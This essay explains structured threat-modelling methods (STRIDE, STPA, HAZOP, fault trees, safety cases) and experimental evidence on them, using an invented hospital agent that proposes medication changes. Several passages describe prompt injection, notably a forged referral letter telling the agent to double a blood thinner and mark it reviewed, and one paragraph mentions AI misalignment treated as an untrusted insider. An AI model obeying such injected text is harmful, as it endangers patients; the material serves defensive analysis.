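# Structured threat modelling for high-consequence AI deployments: how much process helps, and when it becomes a compliance exercise

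## What is structured threat modelling, and when is an AI deployment high-consequence?

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system, preferably early in its life, to find out what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. The written result, called a threat model, describes the system, what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and the response to each problem. The name comes from software security, but the practice is older. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers were searching military equipment for possible failures as early as the 1940s. Threat modelling is structured when a fixed procedure, rather than the analyst's habits, determines which questions the team asks, about which parts of the system, and in what order.

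In an invented example, a hospital runs an AI agent, meaning a language model that can operate other software as well as write text. The agent reads patient records and referral letters from outside practices. It proposes changes to medication orders and carries out each change once a clinician clicks to approve it.

### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, developed the four questions that most threat modelling now follows between 2006 and 2014. He explains the wording of each in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024). Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, added one word to the questions and adopted them in *What is threat modeling?*, part of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of principles.

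Teams usually answer "What are we working on?" with a diagram. For the hospital agent, it would show the patient records, the inbox for referral letters, the language model, the ordering software, the clinician's screen and the flows between them. Shostack avoids the word "building" because it encourages a team to analyse finished parts too, which are hard to change, and the team then endlessly reopens old decisions. He concedes in a footnote that some threats appear only when someone looks at how the parts combine, but he thinks that as the view widens, it yields less and less that a team can act on. That trade-off seems fair for a mobile app but less so for the hospital, where the model and the ordering software might each pass inspection and harm could still result because the ordering software accepts whatever the model sends under a doctor's name.

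Shostack deliberately keeps "What can go wrong?" loose, so that people without security vocabulary can answer it and nobody has to argue over what counts as a threat. A nurse might answer that two patients on the ward share a surname, while a security engineer might say that a referral letter could contain text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). Structured methods help mainly with this question, by supplying prompts that the team must go through for each part of the drawing. The best-known set is Microsoft's STRIDE, which covers six kinds of threat.

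A team can answer the third question, "What are we going to do about it?", by reducing a risk, removing it, accepting it or passing it to someone else. The hospital could stop the agent from handling blood thinners, add a pharmacist's check, or accept a risk and record why. Some threats to AI systems have no complete fix. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that nobody is likely to eliminate prompt injection, so defences against it can offer only statistical assurance.

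"Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check on whether the team had a diagram and had found some threats. A hospital that can show only that it has a diagram has answered the question in this oldest and weakest form. Shostack later extended the check to whether anyone had filed the problems and then fixed them, and he now takes the question to mean whether the work was both effective and efficient. The Manifesto's version asks about a "good enough" job, which he finds kinder to beginners but harder to assess over time, since it is unclear what good enough would be. Another guide drops the question from the basic set on the ground that teams can deal with it elsewhere. Shostack replied on his blog that teams often give such retrospectives too little attention.

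### Attackers and accidents

Security analysis differs from safety analysis in assuming an adversary. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety work keeps a system from harming its surroundings, while security work keeps the surroundings, often hostile people, from harming the system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes them by intent, treating unintended failures as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems.

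Intent is the more useful distinction for an analyst because it changes what they can assume about probability. Suppose the agent misreads the dose in one referral letter out of ten thousand. If this happens only by accident, the hospital can estimate how many wrong proposals it will see in a year and how many a pharmacist will catch. But an attacker who discovers which kind of letter causes the misreading can send that kind every time, so the one-in-ten-thousand rate no longer predicts how often the agent will be wrong. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), the measures developers take to align language models reduce accidental harm but do not hold up well against people who set out to defeat them.

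An agent needs both analyses because an accident and an attack can create the same hazard. Safety engineers define a hazard as a state of the system that leads to harm under bad enough conditions, whether or not anyone intends it. An active order for a dose that the patient cannot tolerate is a hazard, and it can result from a misplaced decimal point in a genuine letter or from an instruction in a forged one. Ordinary software mostly keeps data and commands separate. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* points out that generative AI systems blur this boundary because the model can interpret natural language as something to execute, so any letter in the hospital's inbox could also act as a command. Even without an attacker, an agent that works with less human oversight has more room to misread what its users intend, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes.

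In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) add a case that the older division lacks. They distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary; mistakes, where there is no adversary; and misalignment, where the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider. They set mistakes aside because they are concerned with harm on the scale of humanity and expect ordinary safety engineering to make mistakes of that size very unlikely. A hospital can't set mistakes aside, because one wrong dose can kill a patient and a mistake is probably the most likely cause of a wrong dose.

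Fixing a safety or security problem can also create a problem of the other kind. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety and security terms in Chinese, points out that a safety mechanism can give attackers something new to attack. If the hospital blocks every drug to which a patient's record shows an allergy, it prevents a common accident, but it also lets anyone who can plant a false allergy in a referral letter stop the patient's antibiotic. Khlaaf would reserve the word "threat" for security and run threat modelling inside a wider safety assessment, because she thinks security methods are poorly suited to harms done *by* a system. Shostack's second question covers both kinds of harm, and using "threat model" in this wider sense does no damage as long as someone actually looks for both.

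### Which deployments are high-consequence

A use of an AI system is a high-consequence deployment if its worst plausible outcome is death, large-scale damage or irreversible harm. The definition applies to the use, not the model, so using the hospital agent's model to summarise comments about the canteen would not qualify.

Whether a use meets the definition depends on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it, and how far the system can act without a person. Guidance on AI agents from Singapore's regulator IMDA uses a similar set of properties, but with the scope of the agent's actions in place of severity. Severity includes both how bad the direct effect is and how many people or systems it affects, which *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, treats separately. For example, leaking credentials to a thousand people instead of one widens the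 exposure without making the credentials more sensitive.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automating software security, ranks reversibility first among its criteria for automating an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". Reversibility is easy to misjudge. *AURA-Eval* assesses both whether someone can restore the data and whether someone can undo the real-world effect. For example, software can cancel a medication order at any time, but once a nurse has given the drug, cancelling corrects the record and does nothing for the patient. The agent's action is therefore reversible for perhaps an hour, and the hospital should classify it by what happens after that.

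How far a system can act without a person affects how plausible the worst outcome is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, on which a system that "suggests an action, but only proceeds if the human approves" has low autonomy. The hospital agent nominally fits that description. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on agents in banking, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) count a deployment as having human approval only if its approval logs show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes refuse them. If the logs show people accepting by reflex, they move the deployment up a tier, to agents that handle a whole task and involve a person only to ask for help. Two hospitals running identical software could therefore belong in different tiers if their clinicians review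 proposals differently.

More autonomy does not always mean more danger. Judging by the action alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read as a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, though sensitive data can change that ranking. They also think that an agent with no human approval and a well-tested way of stopping safely may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive supervisor. The hospital agent resembles the wire-transfer assistant because a single click approves a grave action that soon becomes irreversible. It is a high-consequence deployment even if the clinicians are usually careful, because one lapse could plausibly lead to a patient's death.

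Most current uses of agents fall well short of this threshold. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's own products. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most actions were low-risk and reversible, a tiny fraction were irreversible, and software engineering dominated, with early signs of use in healthcare. The data come from one company's products, and a count of actions is a poor guide to where the harm lies. Still, they give some reason to think that if every agent had to go through a demanding procedure, most of the effort would go to agents that do not need it.

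### What the two sides disagree about

Advocates of structured methods argue that experts left to themselves miss whole classes of threat without noticing. An engineer who has spent a career on break-ins will think of the forged letter but may never think of the shared surname. Khlaaf therefore wants assessors to go through every category on a list, including those they do not perceive as risks. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observes that the leading AI developers describe workshops and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks but no systematic way of finding hazards. He thinks that without one, nobody can be very sure that all significant risks have been found.

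Sceptics reply that a procedure uses up the attention it is supposed to direct, because a team filling in its two-hundredth table cell is not thinking about the ward. The finished table also looks equally thorough whether or not anyone thought hard about it, so a manager who sees it may approve a deployment they would have held back if the team had admitted it was unsure. Khlaaf supports this objection as well, warning that AI developers who borrow the vocabulary of safety and security without its rigour may give a "false sense of assurance".

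The Threat Modeling Manifesto supports both sides of the argument over process. It recommends a systematic approach for thoroughness and lists reliance on a gifted individual, the "Hero Threat Modeler", as an anti-pattern. It also values finding and fixing design problems above "checkbox compliance", and people above processes. This is less contradictory than it looks, but the manifesto draws on experience rather than measurement, as do most general claims on either side.

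Some of the quarrel comes from the word "process", which covers three separate purchases.

In a more systematic search, the team asks a fixed set of questions about every part of the system. This takes hours of skilled people's time, and it can find threats that nobody would otherwise have raised.

More documentation means writing down the system, the reasoning and the decisions in greater detail. This takes work to write and even more work to keep up to date. Writing may occasionally expose a gap, but a document mostly preserves what people have already worked out. According to the Manifesto, dialogue creates the understanding, and documents record it and make measurement possible. The benefit comes later, for example when the vendor replaces the model inside the hospital agent and a good record shows which conclusions depended on the old one.

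In a more independent review, people who did not build the system check the work. The hospital has to pay fees, accept delays and give the reviewers access to confidential records, but it gets some protection against wishful thinking. Shah and colleagues recommend separating the team that attacks a system from the team that designs its defences, because otherwise the two may share blind spots.

The assurance levels that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks show how far documentation and the search for threats can diverge. At the lowest level, someone compiles the bank's own documents and settings, runs nothing, and may claim only that this is what the bank believes it has deployed. At the next level the bank tests the agent, and at the highest an independent assessor runs the tests. Each step up improves the evidence or the independence, but no step by itself widens the search. If the hospital's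 test scenarios include no forged letter, an outside assessor who runs the same scenarios will pass the agent too. Sceptics mainly criticise documentation, while advocates' claims are mainly about search, so both can be right.

Recall and precision make the claims about search testable. Recall is the share of real threats that an analysis finds, and precision is the share of reported threats that are real. Suppose the hospital agent faces 20 real threats, and two teams analyse it, one by open discussion and the other with a structured method.

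| | Threats reported | Of these, real | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 10 | 8 | 8/20 = 40% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Structured method | 40 | 14 | 14/20 = 70% | 14/40 = 35% |

The structured team found six more real threats and reported 24 more false ones. If each false report takes half an hour to dismiss, that adds twelve hours to the time spent on the method itself. The extra time is well spent if one of the six is the forged letter, but wasted if all six are trivial. The hospital can't tell which from either figure, because both count every threat equally. Longer documents would barely change the two figures. An independent reviewer could improve both by removing false entries and by using knowledge the team lacked to find real threats it missed.

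Nobody knows how many real threats an actual system has, unlike the invented example with its 20. Researchers who measure recall therefore have to draw up a reference list, often with the help of experts. If none of those experts thought of a threat, the list omits it, and overlooking it doesn't lower a team's measured recall.

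## How do the main structured methods work?

The main structured methods differ in how they model the system and what the team asks about each part, so they tend to reveal different kinds of problems. The hospital agent illustrates these differences.

### STRIDE on the hospital agent

STRIDE stands for six things an attacker might do. Spoofing means pretending to be someone else, tampering means changing data or code, and repudiation means doing something and plausibly denying it later. The other three are information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have).

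*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) divides the method into four steps. The team first draws the system and writes down its security assumptions. It then matches each part of the drawing to the threat categories that apply, works out concrete threats for each match, and documents the threats.

The drawing is a data flow diagram. The hospital's diagram has two outside parties (the referring practice and the clinician), two processes (the agent and the ordering software) and two data stores (the referral inbox and the patient records). Seven flows connect them. A letter goes from the practice to the inbox, and from the inbox to the agent. The agent reads the patient's record and sends the clinician a proposal, and the clinician sends back an approval. The agent then sends the order change to the ordering software, which writes the new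 medication into the record. The team also marks trust boundaries, the lines where data arrives from people or systems that the hospital has no reason to trust. The obvious one is between the referring practice and the inbox.

Only some categories apply to each kind of part, and the standard mapping gives the number of cells to consider:

| Kind of part | Number | Categories that apply | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
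| Outside party | 2 | spoofing, repudiation | 4 |
| Process | 2 | all six | 12 |
| Data store | 2 | tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 6 |
| Data flow | 7 | tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 21 |
| Total | 13 | | 43 |

Elevation of privilege is one threat to consider for the agent. A referring practice is allowed to send letters but not to prescribe. Suppose a letter tells the reader to double the patient's blood thinner and mark the change as reviewed. If the model treats that as an instruction, whoever wrote it can use the agent's access to the ordering software. The hospital could have the software refuse any change unless a clinician has approved that exact drug and dose through a channel the model cannot write to. Another analyst might file the same threat under tampering. In *Threat Modeling*, Microsoft's own account of the method, Hernan, Lambert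 and colleagues advise against worrying much about such labels and welcome a little redundancy between cells.

In a repudiation threat involving a clinician, a patient comes to harm and the clinician says that the screen showed a different dose. If the log holds only the time of the click, nobody can check whether that is true, so the hospital should also store what the screen displayed.

In a denial-of-service attack on the flow that carries approvals, an attacker stops them from reaching the agent. The clinician approves a new dose and believes it is in force, but the patient stays on the old one. People brainstorming attacks on a hospital without a structured method would probably miss this, because nothing visible happens.

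The method includes trees of typical threats to help a team fill in the cells. The reference book that Scandariato and colleagues used has twelve. Whether a branch applies depends on the assumptions from the first step. If the hospital has assumed that no outsider can listen in on its internal network, the team will rule out eavesdropping on most of the seven flows, and much of the analysis will then depend on that one assumption.

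Many of the 43 cells will yield no real threat. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and concedes that many or most of them are not meaningful. For example, it doesn't matter who calls some interfaces. Hernan and colleagues let teams spend more effort on exposed flows than on sheltered ones, so the flow that brings letters in from outside deserves more time than the one between the ordering software and the record.

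### Why a full list helps, and where it stops

Somebody who thinks freely about a system is limited by what they know and, as Hernan and colleagues point out, by what they happen to remember at the time. Working through every cell mostly removes the second limit. An engineer who knows that messages can get lost may still not think about lost approvals until they reach the relevant cell. This is probably why Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, could describe the procedure as usable by non-experts. The procedure helps much less with missing knowledge. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection may write nothing useful in the cell for "elevation of privilege, agent".

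A more serious limit is that the table covers only what is in the diagram. Hernan and colleagues give the example of a made-up sales system whose first diagram shows data entering an analysis database that nobody reads. A designer might call the readers out of scope because the customer never mentioned them, but an attacker will not respect that scope. Hernan and colleagues therefore suggest some rules of thumb for checking a diagram, such as that every data store needs a writer and a reader, and that data never moves from a person to a disk without a process in between.

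The hospital's diagram breaks that last rule because it shows letters moving straight from the referring practice into the inbox, when a mail server must receive them. Adding the server adds one process (six cells) and one flow (three cells), which brings the total from 43 to 52. Checking the original 43 cells more carefully would not have revealed the missing nine.

A diagram can also hide parts of a system by being too coarse. The hospital drew the agent as a single process, but inside it ordinary software joins the hospital's standing instructions, the referral letter and the patient's record into one text for the model. Microsoft's guidance *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats this assembly of the prompt as a security boundary in its own right. The hospital's diagram has the assembly inside a circle, so it has no cell.

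Because the team examines one part at a time, it can miss threats that arise only when parts combine, even if its diagram is perfect. Hernan and colleagues explain that connecting systems often breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. For example, the people who wrote the ordering software may have assumed that a doctor types every order and so has thought about it for at least as long as the typing takes. That is no longer true after the hospital connects the agent, even though the ordering software hasn't changed.

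### What AI-specific catalogues and guidance add

Catalogues of known attacks help fill gaps in a team's knowledge. MITRE ATLAS is a public collection of techniques that attackers have used, or researchers have demonstrated, against AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most important risks in applications built on language models. The list includes prompt injection and "excessive agency", meaning that an agent has more permissions or independence than its task requires. A hospital engineer with the OWASP list open will know what to write in the cell about elevation of privilege. Both catalogues are organised around security, though, so they can miss problems that aren't attacks, such as a record that changes between a proposal and its approval.

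Microsoft's guidance covers more of the accidental failures. It recommends starting with what the team wants to protect, including things that no diagram shows, such as users' justified trust in the output. It also covers failures that involve no attacker, in which people overestimate the system, use it for something its designers never intended, or accept wrong answers because the errors are hard to spot. A clinician who approves by reflex is one example. The guidance also recommends deciding early which actions the system must never take. The hospital might rule that the agent must never change a blood thinner, regardless of what is in the letter or who approves the change.

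The guidance is less convincing on priorities. Microsoft rejects the usual practice of multiplying impact by likelihood, arguing that a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. It wants impact to determine priority and likelihood to determine only the form of the response. Whether this is good advice depends a lot on scale. A hospital that processes 300 letters a day will see a one-in-a-million error about once in nine years, whereas a vendor serving a thousand such hospitals will see it about twice a week. The vendor should follow the advice. But in the hospital, dozens of the listed threats could kill a patient, so ranking by impact alone would put them all first.

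### STPA on a single command

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for systems in which software and people share control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps, which the hospital can apply to the command "carry out the order change".

The team begins by listing losses, which are outcomes the people involved cannot accept. For the hospital, these include a patient's death or injury and the leak of a patient's records. The team then names the hazards that could lead to each loss, such as "a patient has an active order for a dose they cannot tolerate". Leveson and Thomas insist that a hazard describe the state of the whole system. "The model misreads a letter" doesn't qualify because it is only one of many causes of the hazard, and a team that writes it down this early tends to overlook the others. They also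 suggest merging hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Negating a hazard gives a constraint, such as "no patient may have an active order for a dose they cannot tolerate".

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downward and feedback runs upward. The clinician sits above the agent, the agent above the ordering software, and the ordering software above the medication that reaches the patient. Every controller, human or software, acts on a picture of the current situation, which the handbook calls its process model. The clinician's process model is what they believe about the patient. The agent's is more or less the text given to its language model, plus whatever the surrounding software stores.

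In the third step the team considers the four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Way of being unsafe | "Carry out the order change" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The agent does not carry out an approved stop order while the patient is reacting badly to the drug |
| The controller gives the command | The agent carries out a dose increase when the patient's kidneys can no longer clear the drug |
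| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent starts a new blood thinner before it has stopped the old one |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable to a single change, but relevant if the agent manages a course of steadily falling doses |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, but their claim applies only to the left-hand column. The context makes each entry in the right-hand column dangerous ("when the patient's kidneys can no longer clear the drug"), and people still have to identify those contexts.

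The handbook forbids a team from deleting the second row on the grounds that a clinician approves every change. STPA is a worst-case method, the safeguard may fail when it is needed, and nobody would deliberately design the agent to give the command just because someone might catch it. This rule seems right for a hospital whose safeguard is a single click.

The last step is to explain how an unsafe command could occur. At 9:00 the agent reads the record and proposes a higher dose, which is correct for the figures it has. At 9:20 a laboratory result is added to the record and shows that the patient's kidney function has dropped sharply. At 9:40 the clinician returns from the ward round, reads the proposal, which still displays the 9:00 figures, and approves it. The agent carries out the change, and the ordering software accepts it as a valid order.

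No component has failed. The model read the letter correctly, the laboratory reported promptly, and the clinician made a reasonable decision on the figures they had. But the design has no feedback to tell the clinician or the agent that the record has changed since the proposal. The team can derive two requirements from this scenario: the agent must reread the record immediately before acting, and an approval must lapse if a relevant value has changed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) teaches the same pattern with a spacecraft. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the computer interpreted the vibration as a touchdown and switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air.

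STRIDE would not naturally lead a team to the out-of-date approval, because nobody is attacking anything. STPA can cover attackers too. At this stage, Leveson and Thomas add one question, whether an adversary could introduce the flaw. Someone able to delay laboratory results could cause the same overdose. They do not supply a list of attack techniques, so an analyst who knows little about security will get less from the question than from STRIDE and a catalogue. A control structure also usually omits purely physical relationships, such as two similar vials standing side by side on a shelf.

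Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted the steps of STPA to agents like the hospital's. In their example, a user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting, so a calendar agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. They start from what each affected person values, define a loss for each value, ask which behaviour could cause that loss, and write requirements. They then translate the requirements into rules that separate software would enforce on every action the agent takes.

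To test the idea, they built a formal model of such a system and had a program search it for violations. The program quickly found private data leaking into an email when the rules were absent, but with the rules in place it found no violation in any sequence of steps up to the length it searched. This result is about a model, and in a real system the guarantee would depend on someone correctly labelling the private data. Still, the approach suits the hospital because "Every order change must directly follow a fresh reading of the record" is a rule about the order of actions, which software can enforce without relying on the language model's judgement.

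### HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and attack trees

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of specialists combines guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" with properties such as flow or temperature, and asks of each resulting deviation what could cause it and what would follow. The method comes from the chemical industry. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for the Finnish nuclear safety programme, also describes a version for software with longer guide phrases. One of them, "within range, but wrong", suits a language model very well. A line of the hospital's table might read:

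*Dose sent to the ordering software; within range, but wrong; the agent took 5 mg from an old letter where the current one says 2.5 mg; the upper dose limit does not catch it; display the source sentence beside the dose.*

HAZOP tends to miss harm that involves no deviation from the designers' intent. In the kidney example, the agent sent the dose the clinician had approved, at the time the design specified.

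Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the components, listing how each can fail and what follows:

*Agent; reads micrograms as milligrams; proposes a thousand times the right dose; cause, an unusual abbreviation; remedy, the ordering software rejects doses above a limit.*

Because every row begins with one component failing, the analyst easily overlooks harm that arises from two simultaneous faults, or without any fault. Teikari adds that the method gives no guidance on finding failure modes, which are generally unknown for software. The hospital would depend on someone who has seen language models go wrong in many ways.

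Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For the hospital:

*Patient gets an order for an intolerable dose = the agent proposes the dose AND the clinician approves it AND the ordering software's limit lets it through.*

The wrong proposal could in turn come from a misread letter OR a forged letter OR an out-of-date record, which gives three combinations that suffice for the event. If the causes are independent, the analyst can multiply their probabilities. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 contains such a dose, the clinician overlooks one in ten of those, and the limit lets one in five through. Then

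0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002,

or one dangerous order in 50,000 proposals. But the same property of a dose, that it looks plausible, makes both the clinician and the limit less likely to stop it. If the agent's errors are mostly plausible ones, so that the clinician overlooks half and the limit stops none, the figure becomes 0.001 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The tree looks the same in both cases, and the danger is 25 times greater. With a forged letter the calculation means even less, because the attacker can choose a dose that will get past both.

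Teikari would leave out the probabilities for software, since conventional software either contains a given error or does not. A language model, however, can give different answers to the same letter, so the hospital could measure its error rate, though only for the kinds of letter the hospital had tested. Another weakness, according to Teikari, is that the method does not help a team choose the unwanted event, so a team that never thinks of "patient goes without a necessary drug" will not draw a tree for it.

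An attack tree has the same form, with an attacker's goal at the top:

*Give a particular patient an overdose = send a forged letter that the model obeys OR steal a clinician's password OR bribe someone with access.*

The team can keep splitting each branch until it reaches steps whose cost and difficulty it can judge, then see which route is cheapest for the attacker. An attack tree omits accidents and attackers whose goals nobody imagined, such as a person who wants to embarrass the hospital and does not care which patient suffers.

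### Leveson's case against the older methods

FMEA dates from the 1950s, and HAZOP and fault trees from the 1960s. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that these methods all assume a component fails, or a condition drifts until one does, and a chain of events then leads to the loss. She argues that this model no longer covers enough accidents. *An STPA Primer* (2013), whose opening chapter she also wrote, explains that the model once worked well because engineers could test most design errors out of an electromechanical system before anyone used it, leaving mainly parts that wore out at random. Software does not wear out, and it usually contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. People now supervise automation instead of operating machinery, and they make mistakes because they have lost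 track of what the automation is doing.

Her main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two did react and gave off gas. Liquid in a neighbouring vessel rose too high, so an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare to keep the liquid out, which also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. According to Leveson, the safety devices all worked as designed until the reactor gave way.

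The example supports Leveson's account of how accidents happen better than it supports the superiority of her method. A HAZOP team that asked about "no flow" in the gas line might well have discovered that the protection system could trap gas. The plant's hazard analysts also shared the false belief about the catalyst, so an STPA team there might have recorded it as fact. To guard against this, Leveson recommends recording such assumptions during the analysis and watching for changes that undermine them, which is good advice for users of any method.

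Leveson wants to extend the old assumptions rather than discard them. She calls HAZOP very powerful because its users look for deviations as well as failures. The Primer goes further and claims that STPA finds everything the other techniques find and more. That is a strong claim from the method's inventor, and Teikari noted in 2014 that few people other than Leveson and her students had reported experience with STPA. Leveson now reports that it is widely used in aviation, defence and car-making, but that there are still very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP.

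The usual answer to the limits of any one method is that engineers combine several. Teikari describes how engineers in South Korea did this for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They used an FMEA of the whole system to identify the hazards that software could contribute to, then HAZOP to search the design broadly for suspect areas, and then fault trees to locate the exact error in each area. Combining the last two made up for the narrowness of fault trees and HAZOP's lack of detail.

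This answers the complaint that each older method is narrow, but it does not fully answer Leveson's criticism. All three methods in the Korean project start from something failing or deviating, so combining them does not catch what all three miss. The hospital would do better to combine STPA, for commands that are wrong even though everything works, with STRIDE and an attack catalogue, for the forged letters. It might add a fault tree for the one or two events it fears most. Teikari found very little reported experience of combining STPA with the older methods, so this suggestion rests on reasoning about what each method leaves out. Combining methods also takes more effort. Teikari estimates that HAZOP and FMEA need at least four people each, while one person can carry out STPA but needs considerable expertise in it.

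### How the results feed a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top-level claim names that use. Narrower claims are together supposed to establish it, and each is supported by evidence, with the assumptions on which that evidence depends. Structured methods supply much of the reasoning that connects the evidence to the top-level claim. STPA already includes some of these connections, because Leveson and Thomas have analysts trace each unsafe command to a hazard and each hazard to a loss.

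For the hospital, part of the argument could run as follows:

- **Claim:** on the two wards where it operates, the agent does not leave a patient with an active order for a dose they cannot tolerate.
- **Narrower claim:** the agent never acts on an approval after a relevant value in the record has changed.
- **Evidence:** software outside the model performs the check, and in a test in which staff altered 200 records between proposal and click, every approval lapsed.
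- **Assumption:** laboratory results reach the record within minutes.

If a backlog at the laboratory makes the assumption fail, the agent will re-read the record, find nothing new and go ahead. A reviewer who sees the assumption in writing can ask the laboratory about its delays, which the 200 successful tests would never have prompted anyone to do.

STRIDE's cells contribute to the argument in the same way, with a response and some evidence for each threat the team took seriously. The hardest claim to support is that the team found the hazards and threats that matter. Tests of the safeguards don't cover threats that have no safeguard. The hospital can point out that it followed a recognised method, but that is good evidence only if people who follow the method find most of the hazards and threats.

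## Do structured methods find more of the threats?

Experiments have not settled whether people find more threats with a structured method than without one, mainly because almost none included a group that worked without a method. In the most detailed study of STRIDE, the typical team found about a quarter of the threats it should have found, which weakens a safety case that relies on having followed a recognised method.

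### How much do teams find with STRIDE?

Scandariato and colleagues had 41 master's students, in ten teams, apply STRIDE to a system that a news publisher would use to produce and sell digital editions. The students attended three lectures and received a 50-page description of the system. They had a supervised four-hour session and about ten days at home to finish the analysis. On average, a team reported 26 threats, 21 of them correct, and missed another 39. Average precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.36.

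Most of the threats these teams reported were correct, but they missed most of the threats they should have reported. The average recall is higher than most teams managed because two teams did far better than the rest. One found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another found 38 of 60, but the other eight found between 13% and 37%.

To measure recall, two of the researchers went through STRIDE's catalogue of threat trees and decided which entries applied to the publisher's system. They counted an entry as overlooked only if a team gave no example of it anywhere, so a team that described eavesdropping on one connection did not have to repeat it for the others. On average, the teams overlooked nearly two-thirds of the applicable entries, even though the students had the same catalogue and instructions to use it.

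Forgetfulness can't explain that. The researchers looked closely at information disclosure and denial of service, where the teams overlooked the most, and found no single threat that teams kept missing. They had the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students, since the trees for these two categories have 16 and 20 end points. Analysts have to get through a full list for it to make up for what they might forget.

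As with most reference lists, a team loses no points for missing a threat that the catalogue omits. In the hospital example, a team could miss the out-of-date kidney result and still score 100% if the catalogue left it out. The share of all real problems that the students found may therefore have been lower than 0.36.

The teams spent an average of 25 person-hours on the task, about half of it on writing up. They found 1.8 correct threats per hour spent looking for them, or 0.9 per hour with the writing included. Teams that put in more hours did not find more correct threats. This suggests that hours spent are poor evidence of a thorough analysis. But ten teams are too few to detect a modest effect, so the result doesn't show that a hospital could halve the hours without missing more threats.

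Perceived difficulty was a better guide. Teams whose members rated the search for threats as more difficult found more of them, with a correlation of 0.81. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that awareness of the difficulty may lead to better results, but teams that searched harder may equally have learned how difficult the task was. Most students thought STRIDE was fairly easy and did not seem to realise how much they had missed.

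In a third year, another 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. Their diagrams had 47 parts on average, compared with 14 before, and they spent about three times as long. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31. These figures are rough because there were four teams and only one marker, but they don't suggest that the first result was due to chance.

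Results from students may not apply to professionals. Training is probably not the main difference, since the students had more of it than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners had at most two hours. Experience could matter more, because someone who has run a publishing system for years knows which of 60 possible threats deserve attention and may sensibly leave many of the rest off the list. An experiment that gives every catalogue entry equal weight would count those omissions as failures.

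### Does the choice of method matter?

STRIDE comes in two versions. In one, the team examines each part of the diagram separately, and in the other it examines each interaction between parts, such as the agent sending an order to the ordering software. The second version ought to find more of the problems between parts that a part-by-part analysis tends to miss.

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested the two versions of STRIDE against each other with 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, who analysed a home monitoring system. The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, which the replication did not measure. Neither found a significant difference in precision or speed. The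 part-by-part version came out slightly ahead in the first experiment and slightly behind in the second, as one would expect from chance.

| Experiment and version | Precision | Correct threats per hour, by the clock | Per person-hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuma and Scandariato, part by part | 0.62 | 4.35 | 1.1 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, interaction by interaction | 0.58 | 3.27 | 0.8 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, part by part | 0.40 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
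| Mbaka and Tuma, interaction by interaction | 0.43 | 3.57 | 1.8 |

The last column divides the hourly rate by a typical team size, taken as four people in the first experiment and two in the second. The results are close to the publishing teams' 0.9 per person-hour, which included time spent writing up. For planning, a beginner seems to produce about one correct threat an hour, whichever version they use.

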